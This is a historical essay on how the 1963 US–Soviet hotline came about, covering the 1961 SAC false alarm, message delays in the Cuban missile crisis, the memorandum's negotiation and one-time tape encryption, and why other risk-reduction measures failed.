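Officials had considered measures against accidental war before Kennedy took office. Early in 1960, Charles Coolidge led a joint study for the State and Defense Departments to prepare for disarmament talks in Geneva. His report accompanies Secretary of Defense Gates's *Letter From Gates to Herter*. The report's table of contents lists ways to reduce the risk of accidental war among the measures the government could negotiate at the time, but the six actions in its summary do not include them.

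Coolidge also wanted the United States to avoid comprehensive plans that committed countries to stages of disarmament. It should instead offer modest steps to test Soviet intentions and "actually to accomplish at least something". His advice seems to have had a cool reception. Notes filed with the letter outline a reply complaining that the study had not answered its directive and disagreeing with its conclusions.

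On 25 September 1961 President Kennedy presented to the United Nations a programme for general and complete disarmament, under which countries would give up their armed forces in stages, keeping only what they needed to maintain order at home and support a United Nations force. According to the State Department narrative in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the measures to reduce the risk of war included an international commission that would study further steps, with "failure of communication" among its subjects.

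Five months after the CIA had weighed the arguments for and against a direct line, the public American position was that an international commission should study the problem. The commission would exist only if countries accepted at least the start of a disarmament programme that neither side seriously expected to carry out soon. Coolidge had warned about this kind of package, in which even a measure that everyone could accept had to wait for the rest.

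### Four minutes in November 1961

Two months after the speech, SAC had a false alarm. Fryklund (1962) gave the first detailed account in *4-Minute Nightmare*, published in the *Washington Star* on 1 April 1962. He dated the alarm to late autumn 1961, at the height of a crisis over the status of Berlin. A 1962 article in *New Left Review* reproduces a *New York Times* report that gives the date as 24 November.

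At five in the morning, lights on a signal board at SAC's underground headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska, indicated trouble with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, the Arctic radars that watched for Soviet missiles. Officers there knew that an enemy might begin by destroying the radars. They told General Power and tried to reach Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too. The circuits had backups, so in theory they could not all fail together. An attack seemed just as unlikely, because intelligence had found no Soviet preparations and judged that the Soviet Union could only wound the United States before being destroyed itself.

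Without waiting for an explanation, Power picked up SAC's red telephone and ordered the bombers on alert, already loaded with hydrogen bombs, to move to the runways. The lines came back a little over four minutes after they had failed. The radars were intact, and Colorado Springs had not been hit. SAC let the bombers continue to the runways, and half of its bomber force was ready to take off twelve and a half minutes after Power's first order.

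Investigators found that the supposedly separate lines all ran through one point, where the fault had occurred. Fryklund wrote that the exact cause would stay secret. Later accounts name a cause, but they disagree. Disaster-Wise's *Defcon Diaries* (2014) blames a telephone technician who disabled a microwave relay near Colorado Springs, and says SAC used short-wave radio to establish that no attack had taken place. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* blames a switch belonging to AT&T, and claims that only direct contact between an American bomber and one of the radar stations averted a response.

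That last claim probably goes too far. According to Fryklund, bombers that had taken off would have turned back without a further order, and commanders and the president would have had at least two hours to check the alarm before giving that order. His account is also biased, since it came largely from officials who wanted to show that the safeguards worked. SAC was even proud of the episode, because it had not been sure that half its bombers could be ready within 15 minutes. The *New Left Review* article drew the opposite lesson from such incidents, arguing that accidental war would become more likely as weapons multiplied and fallible people had to manage them.

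The four minutes were too short for the two leaders to exchange messages, so a line between them would have been useless. Power also said, in the report that *New Left Review* reproduces, that he had not alerted the president because he suspected a signal failure, so Kennedy did not know of the alarm and could not have telephoned Moscow about it.

The line might have helped a little later, during the Berlin crisis, when half of the American bomber force stood armed on its runways. Anyone in Moscow who learned of this would have wondered why. The CIA draft described a very similar case, in which the president announces his own alert so that the other side will not mistake it for preparation for an attack.

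It is doubtful that American officials would have made the call. They kept the alarm secret for about four months because they feared the public would think an error had brought the country to the brink of war, and because SAC wanted to repair the fault before the Soviet Union could exploit it. From a full explanation that morning, Khrushchev would have learned that a single fault could cut SAC off from its radars. A vaguer message about a technical problem would have kept the secret, but he would have had less reason to believe it. Neither version of the CIA memorandum discusses the problem that the details that make an explanation convincing may be the ones a military command most wants to hide.

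### Both governments ask for better communications

On 18 April 1962 the United States submitted an outline of a disarmament treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which had begun work in Geneva the month before. According to Atomic Archive, the outline called for "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the Secretary-General of the United Nations. It also proposed that countries exchange military missions to improve communications and understanding. Less than seven months earlier, the United States had proposed a commission to study failures of communication, rather than a treaty provision to prevent them.

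Neither Fryklund's article nor the State Department's narrative connects the false alarm to the change in the treaty outline. The alarm became public on 1 April, and seventeen days was probably too short a time for a newspaper article to have changed the outline, but officials had known about the alarm since November.

The provision was also broader than the line Gorkin had campaigned for. It covered heads of government and included the United Nations, so it did not single out Washington and Moscow. That would have partly met the objections the CIA expected from Adenauer and de Gaulle, though the drafters may not have had those objections in mind. But a network linking many capitals is harder to design and agree on than a single circuit between two.

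The Soviet government had presented its own draft treaty on 15 March, with no provisions against war by surprise attack, miscalculation or accident. On 16 July it introduced amendments that, much like the American outline, called for military missions and for better communications between heads of government and with the Secretary-General. They also called for advance notice of large military movements and a ban on manoeuvres involving the forces of two or more states. The ban would have stopped NATO's members from training together, so the Soviet package was much harder for the United States to accept than the communications clause alone.

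From the middle of July, both governments formally favoured better communications between their leaders, but they had no agreement in which to include a clause on them. The Soviet measures could not be separated from the rest of the Soviet programme, and the United States did not offer communications links as a separate measure until its working paper of December 1962.

According to Realtime1960s, a reporter asked Kennedy on 23 July, a week after the Soviet amendments, whether he planned to set up a direct telephone line to Khrushchev for emergencies. Kennedy answered that he had not done so. He said the United States already had communications with the Soviet Union, and he did not think they were the problem at present. "The problem is that there is a difference of viewpoint," he said.

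This was a reasonable comment on ordinary diplomacy, since the two leaders knew each other's position on Berlin and a telephone would not have changed their disagreement. But the reporter had asked about emergencies. A stray bomber or a dead radar line does not come from a difference of viewpoint, and the CIA analysts had seen some value in a link for such cases.

Kennedy did not mention the proposal that his own delegation had made in Geneva three months earlier. He may not have connected a clause in a disarmament treaty with a telephone on his desk, or he may have wanted to avoid giving away part of a negotiating position at a press conference. Either way, his answer is hard to reconcile with the idea that the White House was only waiting for Soviet agreement, because the Soviet amendments of the previous week had given him an obvious opportunity to say he wanted the line.

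By the end of September 1962, work on the proposal consisted of a magazine campaign, a CIA memorandum, similar clauses in two disarmament plans and perhaps a task force's recommendation. There is no sign that anyone had chosen a cable route, a machine or a cipher, or that American and Soviet officials had discussed a separate line between their capitals.

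## October 1962–August 1963: The missile crisis, the agreement and the building of the line

The missile crisis grew out of a secret Soviet deployment. According to Chang and Kornbluh's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1998), Khrushchev reportedly thought of putting nuclear missiles in Cuba while on holiday in the Crimea in late April 1962, and from mid-July Soviet cargo ships left for the island with falsely declared destinations. In April 1961 he had assured Kennedy that the Soviet Union had no bases in Cuba and did not intend to establish any. That assurance no longer held by the summer of 1962, and a faster line would have given him no reason to correct it.

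A direct line could help only once both leaders were looking for a way to end the crisis. American aircraft photographed the missile sites in Cuba in October 1962, and on the 22nd Kennedy announced a naval quarantine to stop more weapons from reaching the island. By the 26th, he and Khrushchev were exchanging terms through embassies, telegraph companies and the radio.

### The messages of 26–28 October

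In his long letter of 26 October, Khrushchev proposed that Soviet ships carry no arms to Cuba and that the United States promise not to invade the island or support anyone else who did. In that case, he wrote, "the necessity for the presence of our military specialists in Cuba would disappear". He did not say outright that the missiles would leave.

According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume XI*, the first section of the embassy's telegram reached the State Department at 6 p.m. Washington time, six hours after the time marked on it, and the last section arrived at 9 p.m. These times help to explain the letter's delay of eleven and a half hours. The six-hour gap is consistent with Sergei Khrushchev's story of a telegraph fault, though it also includes the time spent enciphering the message.

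Distance explains very little of the delay, because even a telegram between two American cities could take over an hour. That same evening, the American mission to the United Nations in New York sent Washington a priority report on its talks with U Thant, the acting Secretary-General. The report was marked 7 p.m. and reached the State Department at 8:19.

Khrushchev's second message arrived almost at once. Radio Moscow broadcast it at 5 p.m. on 27 October, or 10 a.m. in Washington, just as the embassy received the Russian text. Kennedy was meeting the Executive Committee, the advisers he had gathered for the crisis, and he read part of the message aloud as it came in. Its terms were harder than the letter's, because Khrushchev now wanted the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey in return for the Soviet Union removing its missiles from Cuba. The Soviets released the two messages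 a little over 24 hours apart, but Kennedy received them only about 13 hours apart.

Kennedy's reply went out that evening. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed, again by radio, to dismantle the missile sites. Notes of a Joint Chiefs of Staff meeting, included in the State Department's document list *October 28, 1962*, record his message as a Moscow radio broadcast. The official English text in Khrushchev's *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) is a transmission by TASS, the Soviet news agency. Kennedy responded without waiting for a diplomatic copy, telling Khrushchev in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) that he was answering the broadcast "even though the official text has not yet reached me".

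| Message | Sent (Washington time) | Received | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khrushchev's long letter, 26 October | 9:43 a.m., to the American embassy | 9:15 p.m., at the White House | About 11½ hours |
| Khrushchev's second message, 27 October | 10 a.m., by radio and to the embassy | During a meeting that began at 10 a.m. | Probably minutes |
| Kennedy's reply, 27 October | 8:05 p.m., by cable, with copies to the Soviet embassy and the press | Before Khrushchev's answer of 28 October | Unclear |
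| Khrushchev's acceptance, 28 October | By radio | The broadcast before 4:35 p.m., the official text later | Short by radio, longer by official channels |
| Kennedy's second reply, 28 October | 4:35 p.m. to the press, 5:03 p.m. by cable | Unclear | Unclear |

These times account for most of the figures in circulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* gives more than eleven hours for the long letter, which other writers round up to twelve. Time magazine reported in April 1963 that some exchanges during the crisis had taken as long as seven hours, but did not identify them. Writers also give six hours as typical for an official message, which is how long the State Department waited for the first part of the long letter. A Russian outlet gives a range of up to thirteen hours, but none of the messages with a known delay took thirteen hours. The figure may come from the interval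 between the arrivals of the long letter and the second message, but this is a guess.

### Whether the delay endangered the settlement

Kennedy telephoned the British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, on 26 October, probably early in the evening and before he had seen Khrushchev's long letter. According to the State Department record, he said there had been "a couple of hints" that Khrushchev might withdraw the weapons in return for a guarantee of Cuba's territory, but that they were too unofficial to rely on. He said he would have to decide what to do about the missile sites unless a political proposal came within 48 hours. Khrushchev's letter, which offered roughly those terms, had been at the embassy in Moscow since the morning, and the delay used up about a quarter of the time Kennedy thought he had.

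The hints came partly from John Scali, an ABC News correspondent. Aleksandr Feklisov, a Soviet intelligence officer who used the name Fomin, had urgently asked him to lunch that day. By Scali's account, Feklisov asked whether the State Department would be interested in a settlement in which the Soviet Union dismantled the bases under United Nations supervision and the United States promised not to invade. Scali gave him an encouraging answer that evening, and the long letter then seemed to confirm the offer.

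The Soviet leadership may not have authorised the offer. Fursenko and Naftali, in *The Scali-Feklisov Channel in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, write that until 1989 people generally assumed the Kremlin had used Feklisov to test the idea because proper communication had broken down. Feklisov denied this at a conference in Moscow that year. If he was telling the truth, American officials interpreted an official letter in the light of an unauthorised conversation. This did no obvious harm, but a government that relies on unofficial messengers can easily mistake a messenger's own idea for his government's position.

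On 27 October the advisers also had trouble working out the order of Khrushchev's messages. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought a message from Khrushchev to U Thant contradicted the long letter, and he wanted to know which had come first. Somebody had to convert the delivery time from Moscow time to Washington time, and McNamara suggested telephoning to find out when the letter had arrived.

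That evening the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador. In *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, the ambassador reports that Robert Kennedy warned that taking time to find a way out was very risky, because some American generals were "itching for a fight". Robert Kennedy had reason to make the danger sound immediate, since he wanted a quick answer, but the danger was real. At a meeting earlier that day, he had talked of buying time for an air attack on the following Monday or Tuesday.

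Radio was the fastest channel, but it was public. When Khrushchev broadcast his demand about Turkey, the Turks heard it along with everyone else. Kennedy complained that he could no longer discuss the missiles with them privately, and he learned during the same meeting that the Turkish government had already called the idea inconceivable. Telegrams were private but slow. The hotline would later be both fast and private, and its privacy mattered at least as much as the hours it saved.

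The settlement of October 1962 did depend on some ambiguity, although Miller, who sees some value in it, thinks it very dangerous when the stakes are enormous and leaders have to decide in haste. Kennedy had two different proposals and answered the one he preferred. Khrushchev had been vague about the missiles in the long letter, so Kennedy could welcome it and then set his own terms. Work on the bases had to stop, and the weapons had to be made inoperable under United Nations arrangements. Robert Kennedy privately assured Dobrynin that the American missiles in Turkey would be removed, a promise the Americans did not want to put on paper.

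The ten hours between the second broadcast and Kennedy's reply were useful too, because an answer sent in the first half hour might well have been a flat public refusal. Kennedy's advisers spent the time arguing. Some suspected that hardliners in Moscow had overruled Khrushchev, and others that he was stalling while his men finished the missile sites. Kennedy pointed out that many people would consider the Turkish trade a good one, and that the United States would look bad if it attacked Cuba to keep obsolete missiles in Turkey.

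But the late delivery of the long letter produced hardly any of these benefits. The vagueness was in Khrushchev's wording, and a teletype would have reproduced it exactly. Kennedy chose to take the ten hours, after a message that had arrived within minutes. On 28 October, when the two men most wanted a result, both avoided the slow channel.

The delay made a dangerous weekend worse, but how much worse is hard to say, and the evidence doesn't show that it nearly caused a war. With a teletype and a couple of hours for translation, Kennedy could have read Khrushchev's long letter by early afternoon on 26 October, some 21 hours before the second message. A quick answer might have settled the matter before Khrushchev made his demand about Turkey. But Kennedy's advisers might have spent those hours arguing, and Khrushchev might have made the demand anyway.

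### The proposal returns during the crisis

Kennedy had said in July that communications were not the problem. On 24 October, according to a meeting record at the JFK Library, he ordered the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA to take "most urgent action" to improve communications worldwide, particularly in the Caribbean, after a briefing from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Two days later a subcommittee was working on this. The effort concerned the government's links with its own embassies and forces, not with Khrushchev.

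The direct line came up separately. Also on 24 October, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, asked a planning group under Walt Rostow, a State Department official, for a paper on negotiations. The paper is dated 26 October and does not mention the long letter. The planners wanted to use the crisis to reach agreements that would be in America's interest in any case. They listed "safeguards against miscalculations" as one possible subject and gave two examples, an exchange of military observers and "direct communication facilities between US and Soviet national command centers". Both also appear, in slightly different form, in the disarmament outline of April 1962.

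This document is the best evidence that the earlier work affected what happened next. Rostow's group apparently put a direct line on its list before the arrival of the slow letter that, popular accounts suggest, taught Washington it needed a hotline. The group could do this in two days during an emergency because the idea was already in the government's files. Its members also saw the crisis as an opportunity to get such measures adopted. But the line was a minor item in a long paper about Cuba, Berlin and the spread of nuclear weapons, and it would have connected military command centres, whereas the eventual agreement connected heads of government.

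In his message of 28 October, Khrushchev said he wanted to continue exchanging views on disarmament and other ways to relax tension, according to a State Department editorial note. On 30 November Rusk discussed measures against surprise attack with Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet First Deputy Premier. The State Department's *November 1962*, another list of documents, lists a two-page record of their conversation but does not mention a communications link. Even so, the two governments were discussing such measures at a high level less than two weeks before the Americans made their formal proposal.

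### From the working paper to the memorandum

The United States submitted its working paper, *Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication*, to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee on 12 December 1962, 45 days after Khrushchev's acceptance. In the passages Miller quotes, the Americans argued, much as Schelling had, that one government may mistake an accident for a deliberate act, and that in a crisis this misjudgement "may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response". They therefore considered sudden, unexplained military changes dangerous in themselves.

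Unlike the April outline, the paper offered its measures for early agreement, either as a group or one at a time. A communications link no longer had to wait for agreement on other measures, even those in the same paper.

Miller describes the proposal as a link between Washington and Moscow. According to the State Department narrative in Atomic Archive, the paper referred to links "between major capitals", which could include London and Paris. Miller's narrower description may partly reflect what the two governments eventually built.

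The Americans also had to say what the link was for, but the working paper had only a loose trigger, meaning an agreed description of the events that oblige or entitle a party to use a channel. The Americans thought it neither necessary nor desirable to list every situation in advance. They generally wanted to reserve the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis that appeared to threaten one of the two countries directly and was moving too fast for normal consultation. This would rule out a complaint about a routine reconnaissance flight, a use the CIA had worried about in 1961, but either leader could still decide for himself what counted as an emergency.

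Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet delegate, announced Soviet acceptance at a full session of the conference on 5 April 1963. Miller calls this "immediate acceptance", but it came 114 days after the American paper. The two governments then took 76 days to reach an agreement and 71 more to get the line working.

Little is known about why Moscow took so long or why it agreed. The Soviet government already supported better communications between heads of government, having asked for them in July 1962, but it had to give up its insistence that such measures belonged to a larger disarmament programme. The crisis is the obvious explanation for that change, though no published Soviet document confirms it. Khrushchev's use of the radio suggests that he found the ordinary channels too slow.

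The state of the talks in Geneva was probably another motive. The N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest*, an Associated Press report printed in New Zealand on 10 April 1963, describes the conference's draft report to the United Nations as a record of total failure. The delegates had made no progress on a nuclear test ban, general disarmament or the lesser measures. They were about to revise the draft, and the new version would almost certainly mention the agreement in principle on a hotline, which Tsarapkin called the conference's only positive achievement in its first year. Both governments stood to gain from a success that required so little of them. The CIA had also expected Khrushchev to welcome the prestige of a private line to the White House, and nothing that happened in 1963 contradicts this.

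Tsarapkin and Charles Stelle, the American delegate, began private talks on 9 April at the American delegation's headquarters. The Associated Press expected them to call in telecommunications experts and also mentioned political decisions, including whether to admit other countries. The annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding* shows that they also had to choose a route and a backup, divide the rent for the cable, decide who would supply which machines, and find a way to encipher messages without exposing either country's secrets. The annex is longer than the agreement itself, which fills less than a page.

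Neither government seems to have pressed for a telephone. A voice line would have raised the problem of secure scrambling, and Time reported in April that Kennedy feared a few heated words over the telephone might lead to war. Speech could also be hard to make out. Kennedy and Macmillan spoke the same language and were on good terms, yet the American transcript of their call on 26 October marks Macmillan's words as garbled or unintelligible in ten places. Some of the trouble may have been in the recording, because Kennedy's answers suggest that he followed most of what Macmillan said. A conversation with Khrushchev would also have needed interpreters.

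Stelle and Tsarapkin signed the memorandum on 20 June 1963, and it came into force the same day. The two governments promised to set up the link "as soon as technically feasible". The memorandum did not define an emergency or oblige either leader to send or answer a message. It also left out the working paper's example of a fast-moving military crisis, so the condition for using the link became even looser during the negotiation.

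### Britain asks to join

Britain wanted a place in the arrangement. According to the N.Z. Press Association, its government had supported the idea since the Americans first suggested it, nearly a year before. In April 1963 a British spokesman said that his delegation would like to take part in the discussions "at an appropriate time". Joseph Godber, who led the delegation, made no formal attempt to join the first meeting.

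American officials were unenthusiastic about admitting Britain because they thought other countries with claims to great-power status, above all France, would then demand the same privilege. The hotline could become a "hot network" and lose much of its value. France was boycotting the disarmament talks, so only seventeen of the committee's eighteen nations attended, and the French could not press a claim there.

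The American argument had some practical merit. A third government would have wanted a say in the route, the costs and the ciphers, and sending messages to several capitals would have made them less private. But the British request was also about status. Clingendael's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006), which covers the British attempts to become a third partner, argues that since 1962 governments have increasingly valued hotlines for prestige rather than for their use in a crisis. Macmillan could already telephone Kennedy, and had done so during the missile crisis. A place on the hotline would have added a direct connection to Khrushchev and public recognition that Britain belonged alongside the United States and the Soviet Union.

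Only the United States and the Soviet Union were parties to the memorandum that Stelle and Tsarapkin signed, although the cable went through London. The Soviet Union set up separate lines with France in 1966 and with Britain in 1967. The CIA had been partly right to predict trouble with allies, though it had named West Germany and France as the allies likely to complain. Republicans also raised the objection in their 1964 platform, accusing the Kennedy administration of opening a line to a sworn enemy before opening one to a proven friend.

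### The cable, the radio circuit and the machines

The main circuit ran from Washington to London, Copenhagen, Stockholm, Helsinki and Moscow. The Atlantic part used the first transatlantic telephone cable. A radio circuit ran through Tangier, in Morocco. Both circuits were duplex, able to carry traffic in both directions at once, and were open round the clock.

The *Memorandum of Understanding* assigned the leaders' messages to the cable and the operators' own business to the radio. If the cable failed, the operators had to be able to switch all the necessary equipment to the radio promptly. The two governments could add a second cable circuit if experience showed that they needed one. The radio backup was a sensible precaution because the cable crossed so many countries. In later years, a Danish bulldozer driver cut it near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer ploughed it up.

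The United States paid the rent on the section from Washington to London, the Soviet Union paid it on the section from Moscow to Helsinki, and they split the rent between London and Helsinki equally. On the radio circuit, each government paid for its own transmissions, so no money had to change hands.

Each government would write in its own language, so each terminal needed printers for the other country's alphabet. The simplest way to get them was to exchange machines. The United States sent four sets of equipment with Latin letters to Moscow in July 1963, and four sets with Cyrillic letters, made in East Germany, arrived in Washington about a month later. Each set included a printer, a transmitter and a reperforator, a device that punches incoming messages into paper tape. The equipment came with tools, instructions and a year's spare parts, and neither side paid for the other's machines.

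The receiving government translated each message, so Kennedy's staff would have Khrushchev's exact words in Russian and could check a doubtful phrase. If the sender had translated, a translator's poor word choice in Moscow would have reached Washington as if Khrushchev had meant it. The receiving government also controlled how long translation took, and if the message was urgent it could start reading before a polished version was ready.

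### How one-time tape protected the messages

The link needed encryption because the cable passed through four other countries and anybody with a suitable receiver could pick up the radio signal. Neither government was willing to give the other its best cipher machines, so they used one-time tape, a method engineers had known for decades.

A teleprinter represents each letter by five signals, which can be written as ones and zeros. The sender also has a key tape, a roll of paper punched with random characters, and the receiver has an identical copy. The cipher machine compares each signal in the message with the corresponding signal on the key tape. If they are the same, it sends a 0, and if they differ, it sends a 1. Here is the word WAIT in the standard teleprinter code, with a key of four letters chosen for the example:

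| Message letter | Its code | Key letter | Its code | Code sent | Letter it represents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | 11001 | L | 01001 | 10000 | E |
| A | 11000 | N | 00110 | 11110 | K |
| I | 01100 | Y | 10101 | 11001 | W |
| T | 00001 | S | 10100 | 10101 | Y |

An eavesdropper sees EKWY. The receiver's machine applies the same rule with the same key. For the first letter it compares 10000 with 01001 and gets 11001, which is W again.

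The eavesdropper can't do this without the tape, however much computing power is available. If the key had been NDBH, the same four letters, EKWY, would decipher as FIRE. Every other four-letter word also has a key that would produce it, and because the real key is random, all these keys are equally likely. The eavesdropper can therefore learn the length of the message from the intercepted text, but nothing about which word the sender meant.

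This holds only if the key is truly random, as long as the message, secret, and never reused. If clerks used the same stretch of tape for two messages, an eavesdropper could combine the two intercepted texts by the same rule and cancel out the key, leaving a mixture of the original messages that a skilled analyst could probably separate. The method therefore uses a lot of tape. A 3,000-word letter is about 18,000 characters with spaces, and at the usual ten characters to the inch it would need 150 feet of key tape.

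One-time tape also could not, by itself, prove that a message had arrived as the sender wrote it. Someone who controlled the cable and already knew a message's exact wording could change the text by reversing selected signals, without learning the key.

The machine's great attraction for two distrustful governments was that it contained no secrets. An opponent who takes apart most kinds of cipher machine can see how it scrambles letters, and may learn from that how to attack the owner's other messages. A one-time tape machine only compares two rows of signals, and all the security is in the tape. The governments could therefore use a commercial machine made in Norway. The United States supplied four of them for the Moscow terminal, and the Soviet Union paid for them. Soviet engineers who studied the machine or a used tape would learn practically nothing about how the Americans protected their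 other traffic, and the Americans would learn just as little from Soviet tapes.

Each government made the key tapes for the messages it would send, kept one copy and gave the other to the receiving government. Under the memorandum, American tapes for the Moscow terminal went to the Soviet embassy in Washington, and Soviet tapes for the Washington terminal went to the American embassy in Moscow. Each country collected the tapes it received through its own embassy, so it did not have to trust the other's couriers. Embassies had been too slow for the messages of October 1962, but they could deliver the tapes well before anyone needed them.

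The line opened on 30 August 1963. Washington's first message was THE QUICK BROWN FOX JUMPED OVER THE LAZY DOG'S BACK 1234567890, a sentence that tests every letter and number on the machine. A Soviet diplomat later asked the American Secretary of State what it meant. From then on the operators tested the link every hour, the Americans in even hours and the Soviets in odd ones. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and a first-aid manual, and the Soviets sent Chekhov. The American staff avoided passages with a double meaning or an image that might offend, such as Winnie the Pooh, because the bear is a symbol of Russia.

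## Why the hotline was adopted when other prepared proposals were not

On 16 August 1963, two weeks before the hotline opened, Charles Stelle asked the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee to consider the rest of the American package. According to the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-Second Meeting* (1963), he called the hotline and the newly signed limited test ban "initial breakthroughs" and hoped that further agreements would come more easily. He said his delegation had concentrated on measures against unintentional war because it thought they were the most likely to produce early agreement. Yet the hotline was the only one of those measures that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on.

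### The measures in the December working paper

The measures in the American working paper of 12 December 1962 are unusually well suited to comparison because the United States proposed them all on the same day, to the same committee, after the same crisis, and offered to adopt any of them separately. What they had in common cannot explain why only the hotline was adopted.

Besides the link, Stelle named advance notice of major military movements, ground observation posts, and an exchange of military missions (groups of officers stationed in the other country). The paper also suggested supplementing the posts with aerial observation, mobile ground teams and overlapping radars. The last column of the table records events, and the other columns are judgements about what each measure would have involved.

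| Measure | Cost | Intrusion | Checking compliance | Effect on forces | Connection with the crisis | Fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct communications link | Low | None | Each side soon notices a dead line | None | Slow private messages | Agreed in June 1963 |
| Exchange of military missions | Low | Foreign officers in the country | Easy, apart from disputes over what they may see | None | Weak | Still only a proposal in August 1963 |
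| Advance notice of major movements | Low | Each side reveals some of its plans | Hard without observers | Less freedom to move suddenly | Secret Soviet shipments | In 1975, a limited form for large manoeuvres in Europe |
| Ground observation posts | Moderate | Foreign observers at ports, stations and highways | The observers can report obstruction | Secret build-ups become harder | Secret Soviet shipments | Still a subject for negotiation in 1969 |
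| Aerial and mobile observation, radars | High | The greatest | The observers can report obstruction | Secret build-ups become much harder | Secret Soviet shipments | By August 1963 the United States would accept posts without them |

The crisis had exposed two problems: the Soviet government had shipped missiles to Cuba in secret, and the two leaders had then struggled to exchange private messages quickly. The hotline addressed only the second. Observers at Soviet ports, or a rule about announcing large military movements, were more relevant to the first, though neither would have given much protection against a government determined to deceive. In the working paper, as Stanley Center (2020) summarises it, the Americans stressed how easily governments misconstrue each other's behaviour, which is at least as good an argument for announcing military movements as for installing a teletype.

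Soviet support in principle doesn't explain why the hotline was adopted either, because the other measures had it too. According to FAS, both governments' disarmament plans by July 1962 covered military missions, notice of troop movements and better communications. Moscow tied all three to the rest of its disarmament programme, then made an exception for communications.

### Why Moscow made an exception for the link

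By August 1963 the two governments seemed close to agreement on observation posts. On 19 July Khrushchev had again proposed posts at airports, railway junctions, main roads and major ports, and Semyon Tsarapkin told the committee that Moscow no longer objected to posts at airfields. Stelle said that the United States would accept ground posts alone, without the aircraft, mobile teams and radars.

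But Tsarapkin still wanted the observation posts combined with partial disarmament, and he mentioned cuts in foreign troops in both German states. Without such measures, he said, the posts would be "control without disarmament". American troops in West Germany were central to NATO's defence, so cutting them would have been a large concession in return for some observers at railway stations. The Soviet government had once set a similar condition for better communications but had dropped it by April 1963.

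No published Soviet document explains why the hotline was adopted and observation posts were not, but a likely reason is that the hotline gave both sides the same thing, while observation posts would have given the United States more. The Soviet Union hid much more of its military activity, so an American at a Soviet railway junction would probably have learned more than a Soviet observer in America. Moscow could reasonably ask for something in return for accepting the posts. A teletype posed no comparable risk to Soviet secrecy because it showed the Americans only what Soviet leaders chose to write.

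The link also needed no inspectors, because the operators' hourly tests would reveal if either government had let its end lapse. A government that promised to announce its troop movements, however, could secretly break that promise unless someone was watching. The hotline agreement also did not require either leader to send a message, so neither had to fear being accused of violating it by staying silent in a crisis.

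The limited test ban, signed on 5 August 1963, suggests that a proposal's chances of adoption depended more on whether it required inspection than on whether it restricted weapons. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy about a test ban on 19 December 1962, in a letter attached to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Rapport de la Conférence du Comité des dix-huit puissances sur le désarmement* (1963). He thought each country could detect tests in the air, in space and under water with its own instruments. Underground tests were the obstacle he named, and for those he offered three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. Disagreement over the number of inspections was still preventing a treaty the following April. The treaty signed in August restricted both countries' weapons programmes, which the hotline did not. But it left out underground tests,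 so it required no inspectors on Soviet soil, and neither did the hotline agreement.

Two agreements are a small sample, and another Soviet proposal from the same winter failed even though it required no inspection. In February 1963 Moscow submitted a draft non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The members would promise not to attack each other, to settle disputes peacefully and to consult when a situation endangered the peace. The pact would have cost nothing and required no change in anyone's forces. Tsarapkin insisted that it would not be difficult to carry out.

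Western governments had warned that a non-aggression pact might cause trouble within NATO, which Tsarapkin took as a reference to West Germany's attitude to East Germany. The West German government did not recognise the East German state, and a pact that both states joined could look like recognition. The pact therefore had a political drawback for Western governments that its text did not mention, and it offered little in return, since the United Nations Charter already forbade aggression. The hotline gave Washington and Moscow a direct communications link they could use.

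The hotline was also easy to build, and the agreement took effect on the day it was signed, without a vote in the Senate. A test ban treaty needed the Senate's consent, and Khrushchev's letter repeats Kennedy's argument that he could not persuade the senators to accept one without a minimum number of inspections.

The hotline had all these advantages at once, so comparing it with the other proposals cannot show how much each one mattered. The exchange of military missions is the hardest case to explain. It was cheap, did not affect either side's forces and had appeared in both governments' plans. It would have brought foreign officers into each country, but embassies already had military attachés. Stelle was still offering to answer questions about it in August. Tsarapkin responded by proposing a different exchange, which would send representatives to the troops in the two German states,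 where he thought preparations for an attack would be easiest to notice. Perhaps the American version would have achieved too little for either side to pursue it.

### Kingdon's policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon proposed a general explanation of why governments take up some ideas and not others. He thought that three processes run largely independently. Officials come to see certain conditions as problems, often after a crisis. Specialists work on proposals, many of them long before anyone in power wants them. Politics changes through events such as an election or a shift in public mood. A "policy window" opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates, whom Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs", a chance to connect the three. For a short period, a government can then adopt a measure that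 had been stuck.

The economist Milton Friedman had made a simpler version of the point in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends "on the ideas that are lying around". He thought the job of people like himself was to keep alternatives available until a crisis came.

The problem part of Kingdon's account fits the hotline well. In July 1962 Kennedy had said that communications were not the problem. By April 1963, Time was attributing the new agreement to the "nerve-tugging sluggishness" of messages during the missile crisis. The remedy stayed the same even though the problem had changed. Gorkin, Schelling and the CIA's analysts had all worried about accidental war. The missile crisis began with a deliberate deployment, yet the Americans proposed the link in a paper whose title still began with accident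 and miscalculation. This is consistent with Kingdon's view that people with a favourite solution often attach it to whatever problem is getting attention.

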